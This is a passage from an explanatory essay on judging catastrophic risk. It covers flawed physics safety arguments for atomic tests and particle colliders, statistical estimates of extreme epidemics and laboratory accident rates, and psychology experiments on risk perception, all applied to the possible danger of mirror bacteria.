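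$$P(A) = P(T) \times P(M \mid T) \times P(C).$$

For example, if the theory is 99.9% likely to be right, the model 99% and the calculation 99.5%, the chance that at least one of them is flawed is about 1.6%, and most of that comes from the model.

Ord and colleagues give Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as their example of a failed theory. Kelvin calculated how long the planet would have taken to cool and got 20 to 40 million years, but the true figure is about 4.5 billion. They blame a gap in the physics of the day, because radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within, was then unknown. But according to American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin's error was in how he treated the movement of heat inside the planet. John Perry, his former assistant, noticed that convection or something like it could carry heat up from the interior much faster than Kelvin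 had assumed. Lienhard, of the University of Houston, recounts that Kelvin dismissed Perry, and that in 1895 Perry published an estimate of two or three billion years.

According to that account, the error was in the model, and a contemporary spotted it using known physics. This version is a better warning for risk analysts than the one about radioactivity, because they can listen to critics but have no way to check for undiscovered physics. Phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning materials released, is a clearer example of a failed theory.

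A model also failed in Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in March 1954. The designers were some of the best physicists in the world, and they knew their work was dangerous. They expected a yield of five or six megatons and got 15, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. They understood the relevant physics but had left out a reaction in part of the fuel that released a great deal of energy. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* acknowledges that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One of the fishermen died.

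Calculation errors can be embarrassingly simple. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's software expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues mention another case, in which a data-processing mistake reversed the handedness of the molecules in a set of protein structures and researchers had to retract five prominent papers.

### Igniting the atmosphere

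The first global catastrophe that physicists seriously tried to rule out was a nuclear explosion setting fire to the atmosphere. The explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and the energy released might fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere had burned. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) traces the fear to Edward Teller, who raised it at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the probability was very low, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

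The first bomb test went ahead in July 1945. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin summarised the theoretical case against atmospheric ignition only in the following year, in a classified report. They compared the rate at which nuclear reactions could add energy to hot air with the rate at which the air would radiate energy away, since a fire can't sustain itself if the losses are always greater. Where they lacked facts, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. The losses were still greater at every temperature they considered, although the margin shrank as the air got hotter.

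This is about as good as a safety argument gets, because it depends on one comparison and gives a safe answer even under pessimistic assumptions. The report nevertheless mentioned a "distant probability" that the burning might spread in some more complicated way, and called for further work because the experimental basis was poor. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reactions and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. The check was worth making because the report's assurance about attainable temperatures covered only the weapons planned in 1946, and hydrogen bombs would release up to a thousand times as much energy as the first fission bombs.

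Wiescher and Langanke point out that the analysis left out the reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the concentration of that carbon in the atmosphere. The omission had no bearing on ignition, but it shows that a careful list of reactions can leave out one with global effects.

One often-repeated figure from this episode has no such analysis behind it. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly told an interviewer that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis for such a figure in the 1946 report. Bethe, whom Kent consulted through an intermediary, thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and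 that it was far too large.

### The strangelet bound at Brookhaven

Another concern was that the Brookhaven collider, which smashes gold nuclei together, might produce a strangelet, a small lump of matter containing "strange" quarks. Some physicists think such matter could be more stable than ordinary matter. If so, a negatively charged strangelet might attract and absorb one nucleus after another until it had converted the entire planet into strange matter.

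The usual argument for safety, as in the accelerator scare that Hansson recalled, relies on cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. They have struck the Moon at comparable energies for billions of years without destroying it. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) identifies a gap in this argument. A strangelet made on the Moon would move at nearly the speed of light and probably break up in its next collision, whereas one made by two beams meeting head-on could be almost at rest. The paper therefore uses evidence from interstellar space, where cosmic rays occasionally hit each other head-on. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars and eventually destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so the chance of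 making a dangerous strangelet must be below about 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. At 20 billion collisions a year, that gives the bound of two in a billion.

Dar and colleagues concluded that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this is a mistake. A bound of two in a billion per year adds up to one over that period, so it is compatible with almost certain destruction. Over the planned ten years the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁸, which for six billion people allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent also stresses that the bound is an upper limit and that the real risk may be far lower, or zero.

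The derivation takes about 30 steps. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the annual bound. Long derivations are also more open to bias. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, observes that a complicated argument involves many judgement calls about assumptions and data, whereas no amount of bias would make a scientist believe that 2 + 2 = 5.

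Critics soon found specific gaps. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (the Brookhaven machine), Kent (2000) considered, for the sake of argument, a strangelet that lasts longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. It could do its damage in a laboratory, but almost all those made in space would decay before reaching a star, so the supernova record would provide no evidence about the risk. Kent argues that to establish a bound of one in a billion, scientists need about that level of confidence in every assumption behind it.

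Brookhaven's own reviewers, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, accept in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that the supernova bound "evaporates" if strangelets decay in that way. They reply that this loophole does not make dangerous strangelets more likely. A disaster would still require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough, those lumps to be negatively charged, and a gold collision to produce one. They thought each of these unlikely on theoretical grounds. Both sides seem to be right. The case for safety was strong, but it rested mostly on theoretical arguments that gave no number, and the published number was weaker evidence.

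In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, published about five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) identified a more general flaw. Observers can exist only where no such catastrophe has yet happened, so the Earth's survival cannot by itself show that catastrophes are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used evidence from other planets and old stars, whose destruction we would have survived to see. This evidence doesn't work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, because the collapse would spread at the speed of light and give no warning. For vacuum decay they used the date of the Earth's formation, arguing that if space were often sterilised, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. They put the rate of natural catastrophes below one per billion years and the risk from accelerators below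 10⁻¹² a year.

Tegmark and Bostrom's argument may itself be flawed. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent objects that a planet can be destroyed only after it forms, so early and late planets have the same chance of surviving any given period, and the formation date is no evidence of the risk. This is convincing for asteroids and strangelets. It is less convincing for vacuum decay, which would ruin a region of space whether or not planets had formed there, and vacuum decay is the risk for which Tegmark and Bostrom most need the argument. Kent's other objection is harder to answer. Tegmark and Bostrom's final figure assumes that natural collisions are at least a thousand times more likely than the collider to cause disaster, but on Jaffe and colleagues' most cautious assumptions the factor is only about ten.

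### Layers of argument at the Large Hadron Collider

When CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built the more powerful Large Hadron Collider, people worried mostly about microscopic black holes. Johnson describes how the reasons given for thinking the collider safe kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that under some theories this one could. CERN responded in a 2003 report that any black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that most physicists accept but nobody has observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory behind this process questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.

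*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) presents the resulting safety case in several layers. Black holes should evaporate before they reach the detector walls. If they were stable, those made by cosmic rays should carry electric charge, which would stop them inside the Earth and the Sun. Billions would have collected there by now without any visible effect. Only black holes that were both stable and neutral could pass through the Earth when made by cosmic rays but remain in it when made by a collider. Even these would get stuck in extremely dense stars such as white dwarfs and neutron stars, and any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would have consumed those stars long ago.

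Extra layers of argument help when they don't share the same flaws. Suppose two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and either would be enough to establish safety. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. A further one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake that undermines both would make joint failure about a hundred times more likely. Repeating the same argument in different words therefore adds almost no protection, because the two versions share nearly all their flaws.

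The argument from charge is an unusually good backup to the argument from evaporation because it becomes stronger if that argument fails. A black hole would lose its charge through a mechanism much like Hawking radiation, the process that would make it evaporate, so if physicists are wrong about evaporation, black holes probably keep their charge too.

Independence among people is harder to get. Four of the five physicists who wrote the CERN review worked in CERN's theory division, and Johnson notes that about half the world's particle physicists use the laboratory. He also cites a 2007 report that CERN officials had instructions to say the probability of disaster was zero rather than very small. None of this makes the physics wrong, but people who share hopes and colleagues may overlook the same mistake. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team assess the risk, another try to demonstrate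 a danger, and the two repeatedly criticise each other's work. They also recommend that other groups redo the calculations from scratch.

Michelangelo Mangano, who did much of the black hole work, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. According to Johnson, this was the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the laws of physics allowed dangerous black holes. It measures how badly the dangerous theory fits the evidence, provided the astronomy is right. The chance that the collider will destroy the Earth is a different quantity, because it must also include the chance that the astronomy is wrong.

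### Objections to the method

One objection is that if every safety argument might be flawed, it seems that nobody should do anything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that when there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel, much as they did for Hansson's bridge. This answer works for pencils but not for colliders or new organisms, where someone has described a way in which acting could cause a disaster and refraining could not. It also leaves open how implausible a mechanism must be before people may ignore it. That difficulty comes up again in Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about a stranger who offers a vast reward at minute odds.

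The method also applies to itself, as its inventors admit. In their example, the reported risk is 10⁻⁹ and the method raises it to 10⁻⁶. If there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the reader should believe 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. That is still a hundred times the reported figure, so the method makes a difference unless the reader is very sure that it is wrong.

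A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues instead ask how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, then with 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance that the safety argument is flawed and disaster follows must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|¬A) must be below 0.15%. They think it would be too bold to assume a value that low without a substantive argument.

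This is a useful way to find out what a decision depends on, but the answer may be too pessimistic. If a safety argument turns out to be flawed, people still know roughly what they would have known without it, which is seldom nothing. For a black hole disaster, the collider would have to be able to make black holes, and the black holes would have to be stable, lose their charge and grow quickly. Someone who gave each of these four conditions an independent one-in-ten chance would get one in 10,000, which is well under 0.15%. Those numbers are invented, and a physicist might defend quite different ones. Still, the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the Brookhaven safety argument shows that such an argument can fail without the collider turning out to be dangerous.

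### Why doubt also counts against predictions of doom

Ord and colleagues' formula is a weighted average, so the result lies between P(X|A) and P(X|¬A). Doubt about an argument moves the estimate away from the argument's answer and towards what a person would believe without it. If the answer is one in a billion, doubt raises the estimate because almost any other belief would be higher, while doubt about an answer close to certainty lowers it.

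The blogger Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, makes the same distinction between the confidence an argument yields and the confidence a person should have after allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong. In Alexander's example, an election model gives the incumbent a better than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Nobody should bet at those odds, because the chance that the model is wrong is far greater than one in a billion.

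The chance that an argument is flawed is a reason to doubt confident predictions of catastrophe as well as safety reports. Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at 99%, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 5%. The combined estimate is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 80%. That is still alarming, but the chance of avoiding disaster has risen from 1% to about 20%.

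### Why biology rarely offers such firm bounds

Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bounds do not cover disasters that depend on human technology, and give engineered microorganisms as an example. The collider bounds work because natural collisions on the Earth alone have already equalled about 100,000 Large Hadron Collider programmes, by Ellis and colleagues' count, but there have been no equivalent natural trials of mirror bacteria.

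Biologists cannot easily copy the method of the 1946 study of the atmosphere, which needed no natural precedent. The physicists could make pessimistic assumptions wherever they were unsure and still get a safe answer. For mirror bacteria, pessimistic assumptions about immunity, predators and food lead to a prediction of catastrophe. Living things also evolve, so a growth rate measured today may not hold later, whereas the physics of nitrogen fusion does not change. Biologists can occasionally draw firmer conclusions, such as the inference that ordinary viruses could not reproduce in a mirror cell, but this means only that those viruses would not protect against mirror bacteria, and it does not rule out any danger.

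Numerical estimates in biology have a poor record, which is another reason to think a safety calculation may be wrong. Beard and colleagues compared two estimates of pandemic risk from influenza research that were so far apart that at least one must be badly wrong. This is more direct evidence of the problem than any retraction rate.

For mirror bacteria, the chance that an argument is flawed is mostly a reason to avoid extreme confidence. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, but admits a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The sceptic's overall estimate should be about one in 1,000. The same doubts would lower an estimate of 15% only slightly, to about 13.6%. For people in that middle range, testing the individual premises is much more useful than refining the allowance for error.

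## What past epidemics and laboratory accidents can show

When people cannot calculate a risk from theory, they usually estimate it by counting past events, as insurers do to price fire cover. Historians and safety officers have kept records of epidemics and laboratory accidents, but these contain nothing like a mirror bacterium. Using them to judge such a risk means extrapolating to events that are worse than those recorded or different in kind.

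### From recorded epidemics to worse ones

Statisticians extrapolate with extreme value theory, which sets ordinary events aside and models only those above a high threshold. Above such a threshold, the sizes of many kinds of event follow roughly the same family of curves. If an event has already passed the threshold u, the chance that it will exceed some larger size x is about

$$P(X > x \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{x-u}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

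Here β sets the scale and ξ how heavy the tail is. For large x the curve becomes a power law with exponent a = 1/ξ, so the average is infinite if ξ is 1 or more. Dutch engineers have used the method to decide how high to build dykes, because they need to know about the highest sea levels rather than the average.

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) analysed 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but the average was 4.9 million. On their figures, the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza caused almost three quarters of the deaths.

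They set the threshold at about 200,000 deaths, which 25 of the epidemics reached, and estimated ξ at 1.62. That puts a at about 0.62, low enough for an infinite average, although the margin of error is wide enough to allow a finite one. On these estimates, an epidemic that has killed 200,000 people has about a 5% chance of killing 100 million and about a 1% chance of killing a billion. One of the 25 epidemics did kill 100 million, which agrees with the 5% estimate, but none has killed a billion, so the 1% is pure extrapolation.

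An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb stretch the scale of deaths until 7.7 billion, the world population in 2020, moves to infinity. They fit the curve on the stretched scale and convert the result back. This gives an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million for those in the record. The fitted average is higher because it includes disasters that the curve allows but that have not happened yet.

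If Cirillo and Taleb are right, the average of past epidemics is too low an estimate for future ones, and it is a mistake to compare epidemics with car accidents or falls from ladders, whose yearly totals never jump a thousandfold. They want planners to prepare for the extremes rather than the central forecast of an epidemic model, much as the economist Martin Weitzman had argued about climate change.

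### Old death counts and a finite population

Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that many of the death counts are little better than anecdotes. To test how much this matters, they changed every count at random by up to 20% and repeated this 10,000 times. In a separate test, also repeated 10,000 times, they dropped up to seven epidemics at random. The estimates still pointed to an infinite average.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, replies that such tests cannot correct for a biased list. The only epidemic on it between the Japanese smallpox of 735 and the English sweating sickness of 1485 is the Black Death. Ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people are missing. Chroniclers were more likely to record the largest disasters, and a list without the smaller ones makes the tail look heavier than it is. Restricting the analysis to the worst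 epidemics only partly solves this, because some large medieval ones may be missing too. COVID-19 is listed with about 134,000 deaths, its toll in April 2020, so it falls below the threshold.

Corral also shows that a log-normal distribution fits the data equally well. In such a distribution, the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, and the average is finite. Corral simulated sets of 72 epidemics from a log-normal distribution and could not distinguish them from the historical data with any of the tests that Cirillo and Taleb used. The estimate of a rises with the threshold, from 0.34 at 33,000 deaths to 0.45 at 360,000, and passes 1 for the largest epidemics. A log-normal distribution would produce this kind of rise, but a true power law generally would not.

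The population cap makes almost no difference to the fit, changing even the figure for the Black Death by less than 1%. The choice of curve matters much more for the average. For an epidemic that has already killed a million people, Corral calculates an expected death toll of about 20 million from the historical cases, 109 million from the log-normal curve and infinity from the uncapped power law.

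But the disagreement matters less for planning than it seems to. Under Corral's log-normal curve, an epidemic that has killed 200,000 people has about a 4% chance of killing 100 million and a 0.7% chance of killing a billion. At a billion deaths, the two curves differ by less than a factor of two, and Corral agrees that the risk is enormous under either one.

### How often extreme epidemics begin

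Cirillo and Taleb estimated only how bad an epidemic may become once it is under way. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, also estimated how often large ones begin. They compiled a list of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, stopping there because vaccines and effective treatments ended many later ones. For each epidemic with good enough records, they calculated an intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world population. Intensity has no fixed upper limit, so they did not need a population cap. The tail again looked like a power law, with an a of about 0.71.

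The number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, so the calculation lets the rate change over time. If n epidemics begin in a year and each has a probability P of staying below some intensity, the chance that they all stay below it is Pⁿ. Averaging that chance over 20 years and subtracting the result from 1 gives the yearly chance of at least one epidemic above that intensity.

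At the rate of new epidemics seen from 2000 to 2019, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur about once in 879 years, a chance of about 11% per century. One as intense as COVID-19 would occur about once in 129 years. Marani and colleagues also considered a COVID-19 pandemic that nobody tried to slow, which they assumed would kill eight times as many people. They estimated a 17% chance of experiencing an epidemic that severe in a 100-year lifetime, or 44% if new diseases emerge three times as often because of environmental change.

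These figures come from *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, which the journal published in March 2023. Marani and colleagues had originally put the interval for a 1918-scale epidemic at 400 years, with a 95% range of 332 to 489, and the lifetime chance at 38%. The corrected interval of 879 years is far outside that range. The range accounted for errors in the historical death counts but not for errors in the study itself, and Ord and colleagues warned about this gap in reported probabilities.

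Before the correction, Marani and colleagues had also told a conference that a pandemic killing most of the world's population would now occur more often than once in 12,000 years on average, assuming that a vaccine took a year to arrive. This estimate is much less well supported than the one for 1918-scale epidemics, because the 1918 influenza was the most extreme event in their record and, by their figures, killed less than 2% of the people then alive. Nobody has data on whether the same curve continues to 50%.

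### What zero events can prove

No epidemic has ever wiped out humanity. To see how reassuring that is, suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest p that still fits a record of no events is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

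Statisticians use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the rate of an event they have not yet observed. If 1,000 people take a new drug and nobody has a serious reaction, the rate of serious reactions could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, though it could also be zero. To bring the limit down to one in a million, researchers would need three million people without a reaction. The people in the trial must also resemble those who will take the drug later, since results from 1,000 healthy adults are poor evidence about newborn babies.

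For mirror bacteria n is zero, so the rule gives no limit at all.

Human survival is a much longer record. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so the rule of three puts the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes below about one in 67,000. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the same reasoning with different cut-offs. At a constant extinction rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Surviving 200,000 years is about ten times less likely at a yearly rate of one in 87,000 than at a rate near zero, so they consider higher rates improbable. It is about a million times less likely at a rate of one in 14,000, so they consider rates above that almost ruled out. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the one-in-87,000 limit falls to one in 870,000.

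This method doesn't require a list of every way people might die out, so the limit covers natural hazards nobody has thought of. But it applies only to hazards that have stayed constant or become less dangerous. For example, modern travel could spread a disease that would once have killed a single isolated group. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions would need to have raised the old risk at least 14-fold, and perhaps 870-fold, for natural disease to have a one-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction each year.

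Extinction would also take far more than even a terrible epidemic. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The limit on the rate of extinction therefore allows for much higher rates of disasters that kill a large minority of people.

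### The anthropic shadow

Humanity's long survival may be misleading evidence about the risk of extinction, because every observer finds a past without extinction. Tegmark and Bostrom made the same point about the Earth's survival and colliders. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the anthropic shadow in 2010. In its strongest form, it would make 200,000 years of survival worthless as evidence, because people may have needed about that long to develop science.

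Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that a high extinction rate would probably have left us with a shorter history. Suppose species like ours typically died out after 1,000 years, and science typically took a million years to appear. Very few species would develop science, and nearly all of those would have done so after about 1,000 years. Our species has existed for about 200 times that long. When the researchers treat the origin of science as a single chance event, the anthropic shadow raises their upper limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two, however unlikely that event is.

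The reply fails if science always takes the same time to develop. If that time is 200,000 years, everyone who can ask the question will look back on at least 200,000 years of survival, even if the extinction rate is high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible. At an extinction rate of one in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in 500 million, and someone who accepts that much luck should also accept a small chance that science arrives early. They add that art and advanced tools had appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

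It is hard to know how much we can infer about the date of science from the date of early art. Other species are better evidence, because our ability to ask the question depends much less on whether they survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite fossil-based estimates for mammals, the highest of which is 1.8 extinctions per million years for each species, well within their main limits. The anthropic shadow affects only catastrophes that would have left no observers, so it is no reason to distrust the count of epidemics like that of 1918.

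### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

The record of laboratory accidents is shorter than that of epidemics but more relevant, because a mirror bacterium could come only from a laboratory. Beard and colleagues found that two estimates of pandemic risk from influenza research differed by a factor of more than ten million, although both start from the record of laboratory accidents.

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimated the expected deaths from research on enhanced influenza viruses. High-containment US laboratories working with dangerous pathogens had reported four accidental infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. In published models, such an infection had a 5% to 60% chance of spreading widely. Multiplying these figures gives a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a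 pandemic per laboratory-year.

Past influenza pandemics have infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would kill between 1% and 60% of those infected, and estimated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Their figure of 2 million deaths for the mildest pandemic is apparently a slip, since their inputs give about 17 million, which is consistent with the expected toll of 2,000.

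They listed reasons why the result might be too high, including better safeguards in the laboratories that do this work and a possible fatality rate below 1%. It might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the infection rate look lower than it was, and because some other countries have looser standards. Records from a US government institute showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year.

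### Where a factor of 40 million comes from

The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam did some of this research, used the same kind of multiplication. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he concluded that an accidental infection that spread to others would occur in his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. For a laboratory with ten staff, his estimate of the yearly chance is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Lipsitch and Inglesby responded in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

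| Fouchier's assumption | Lowers the estimate by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| None of the reported infections was viral, and the rate should be per person with access | 14 | Zero infections don't prove a low rate, and some people with access seldom enter the laboratory |
| The Rotterdam laboratory has extra safeguards | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccines protect the staff | 3 | For many pathogens, the accident record already reflects vaccination |
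| Exposed staff take antiviral drugs at once | 5 | The record already reflects prompt treatment too |
| Infected staff give off less virus | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more realistic, if the infection is noticed in time |
| Quarantine prevents most contacts | 100 | No data support the number, and many infections go unnoticed |
| The virus spreads less well among people | 2 | Fouchier had earlier called it probably one of the most dangerous viruses anyone could make |

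The chance of an infection accounts for a factor of about 2,000 in the gap, and the chance that it spreads accounts for a factor of about 20,000. Most of the gap comes from three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, none of which is a measured rate for that laboratory.

Fouchier points out that none of the infections was viral. By the rule of three, however, zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with any rate up to 3/2,044, or about 0.15% a year, which is hardly lower than the original 0.2%. He is right that the record contains no evidence of a higher rate for viruses, but it is too short to establish a much lower one.

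Multiplying the factors also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but several depend on someone noticing the exposure. Prompt drugs and quarantine are together supposed to lower the risk 500-fold. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, and is therefore followed by neither, the average reduction is only about tenfold. Lipsitch and Inglesby mention three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff sent out dangerous material that they thought was harmless or did not know was contaminated. The sending laboratory's safeguards could not protect people at the destination.

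Fouchier argues that a fatality rate of 60% is unrealistic because doctors rarely test people with mild bird flu. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that there is little evidence that large numbers of mild cases were missed. Fouchier also says that nobody has recorded an accidental release in more than a century of influenza research. Some people blame a laboratory accident for the Russian influenza of 1977, but Fouchier says that nobody knows what happened.

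Fouchier reasonably argues that a well-run laboratory is safer than average, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agree that an assessment should take some account of this. But an interval of 33 billion years is not credible as an overall estimate, because the chance that one of his assumptions is badly wrong is far larger than the risk he calculated. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is easier to defend, partly because its top is 700 times its bottom. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about how deadly the virus would be.

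### What Gryphon Scientific made of the dispute

Lipsitch and Inglesby had called for a quantitative assessment led by people with no personal stake in the result. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the US government paused new funding for such experiments from October 2014 to December 2017. It also commissioned a study of risks and benefits from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. In its 2016 report, Gryphon judged that data on human error in laboratories were too poor to predict reliably how often accidents would cause infections. It concentrated on relative risk, or how much more dangerous a modified strain would be than a natural one in similar conditions.

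Relative risk is easier to estimate than absolute risk because the rate of accidental infections, the most uncertain number, cancels out. If r is that rate, s the chance that an infection spreads and D the number of deaths if it does, the expected deaths from two strains in the same laboratory are r·s₁·D₁ and r·s₂·D₂. Their ratio is s₁D₁/(s₂D₂). An assessor can therefore rank experiments without resolving Fouchier's disagreement with Lipsitch and Inglesby about how often accidents happen.

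A ratio of a strain's risk to a natural strain's can't show whether the risk is acceptable. A strain ten times as dangerous as a natural one may be tolerable if accidents almost never happen and intolerable if they happen every decade. Gryphon's choice to use ratios was sensible given the data, but it left the main disagreement, about absolute risk, unresolved. The approach would help even less with mirror bacteria, because there is no natural mirror strain to compare them with.

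### An organism outside the record

Of everything in the record, accident rates apply most directly to mirror bacteria, because they depend largely on people and buildings. Staff handling mirror bacteria would still get tired and mislabel samples. If the rate of infections stayed at 0.2% per laboratory-year, ten laboratories working for 20 years would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one infection. Better containment would reduce that chance, but no record is long enough to show that it would fall close to zero.

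Death tolls from past epidemics are much less relevant to mirror bacteria. Corral suggests one reason why these tolls might have a heavy tail. As an outbreak grows, people act to slow it until each case infects about one other person. From then on, chance largely determines how long the outbreak lasts, and a simple model gives a power law with a = 0.5. The model assumes that people infect one another. If a mirror bacterium could multiply in soil or water, as Adamala and colleagues fear, it could infect people who had never met a patient, and keeping people apart would not contain it. The death tolls also leave out harm to crops and wild animals, which is a large part of what Adamala and colleagues warn about.

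Humanity's long survival doesn't help us judge the risks of new biotechnology either. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used it to estimate an upper limit on the rate of human extinction from natural causes, but they exclude new technologies from that limit and name biotechnology as a possible source of higher risks.

The accident record therefore provides only one of the numbers needed to estimate the risk. Suppose a laboratory had a mirror bacterium, and let q be the chance that an accidental infection there led to irreversible spread. If accidental infections occur at a rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year, the yearly risk would be 0.002 × q, which is one in 1,000 if q is 50% and one in 500 million if q is one in a million. Past accidents don't help us choose between those values of q, because they all involved organisms that other life had already encountered.

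## Experiments on how people judge small and hard-to-picture risks

Someone has to use judgement to estimate a number such as q, the chance that one infection with a mirror bacterium leads to irreversible spread, if neither theory nor past accidents can supply it. Psychologists have tested judgements of this kind for decades, mostly by asking students about money, illness and everyday accidents. They have found, in seeming contradiction, that people often treat a small risk as no risk at all and often treat it as much larger than it is.

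### Imagining a disease

In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, first published in 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told undergraduates about an invented illness that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some students read about symptoms that are easy to picture, such as muscle aches and severe headaches, and others read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as vague disorientation and an inflamed liver. Within each group, some only read the description, while others also tried to imagine having the disease. Compared with students who only read the description, those who imagined the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, and those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to.

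The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall or picture it. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment run before the 1976 US presidential election. Undergraduates who imagined Jimmy Carter winning became more confident that he would, and those who imagined Gerald Ford winning leaned towards expecting a Ford win. Several other experiments also found that imagining an event makes it seem likelier. There is less evidence that trying and failing to imagine an event makes it seem less likely, because the earlier experiments had not tested events that are hard to imagine.

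The reversed molecules of a mirror bacterium are about as hard to picture as an inflamed liver, but the untreatable infections or dying forests it could cause are easy to picture. Two people could therefore read the same warning and form opposite impressions, depending on whether they tried to picture the chemistry or the consequences.

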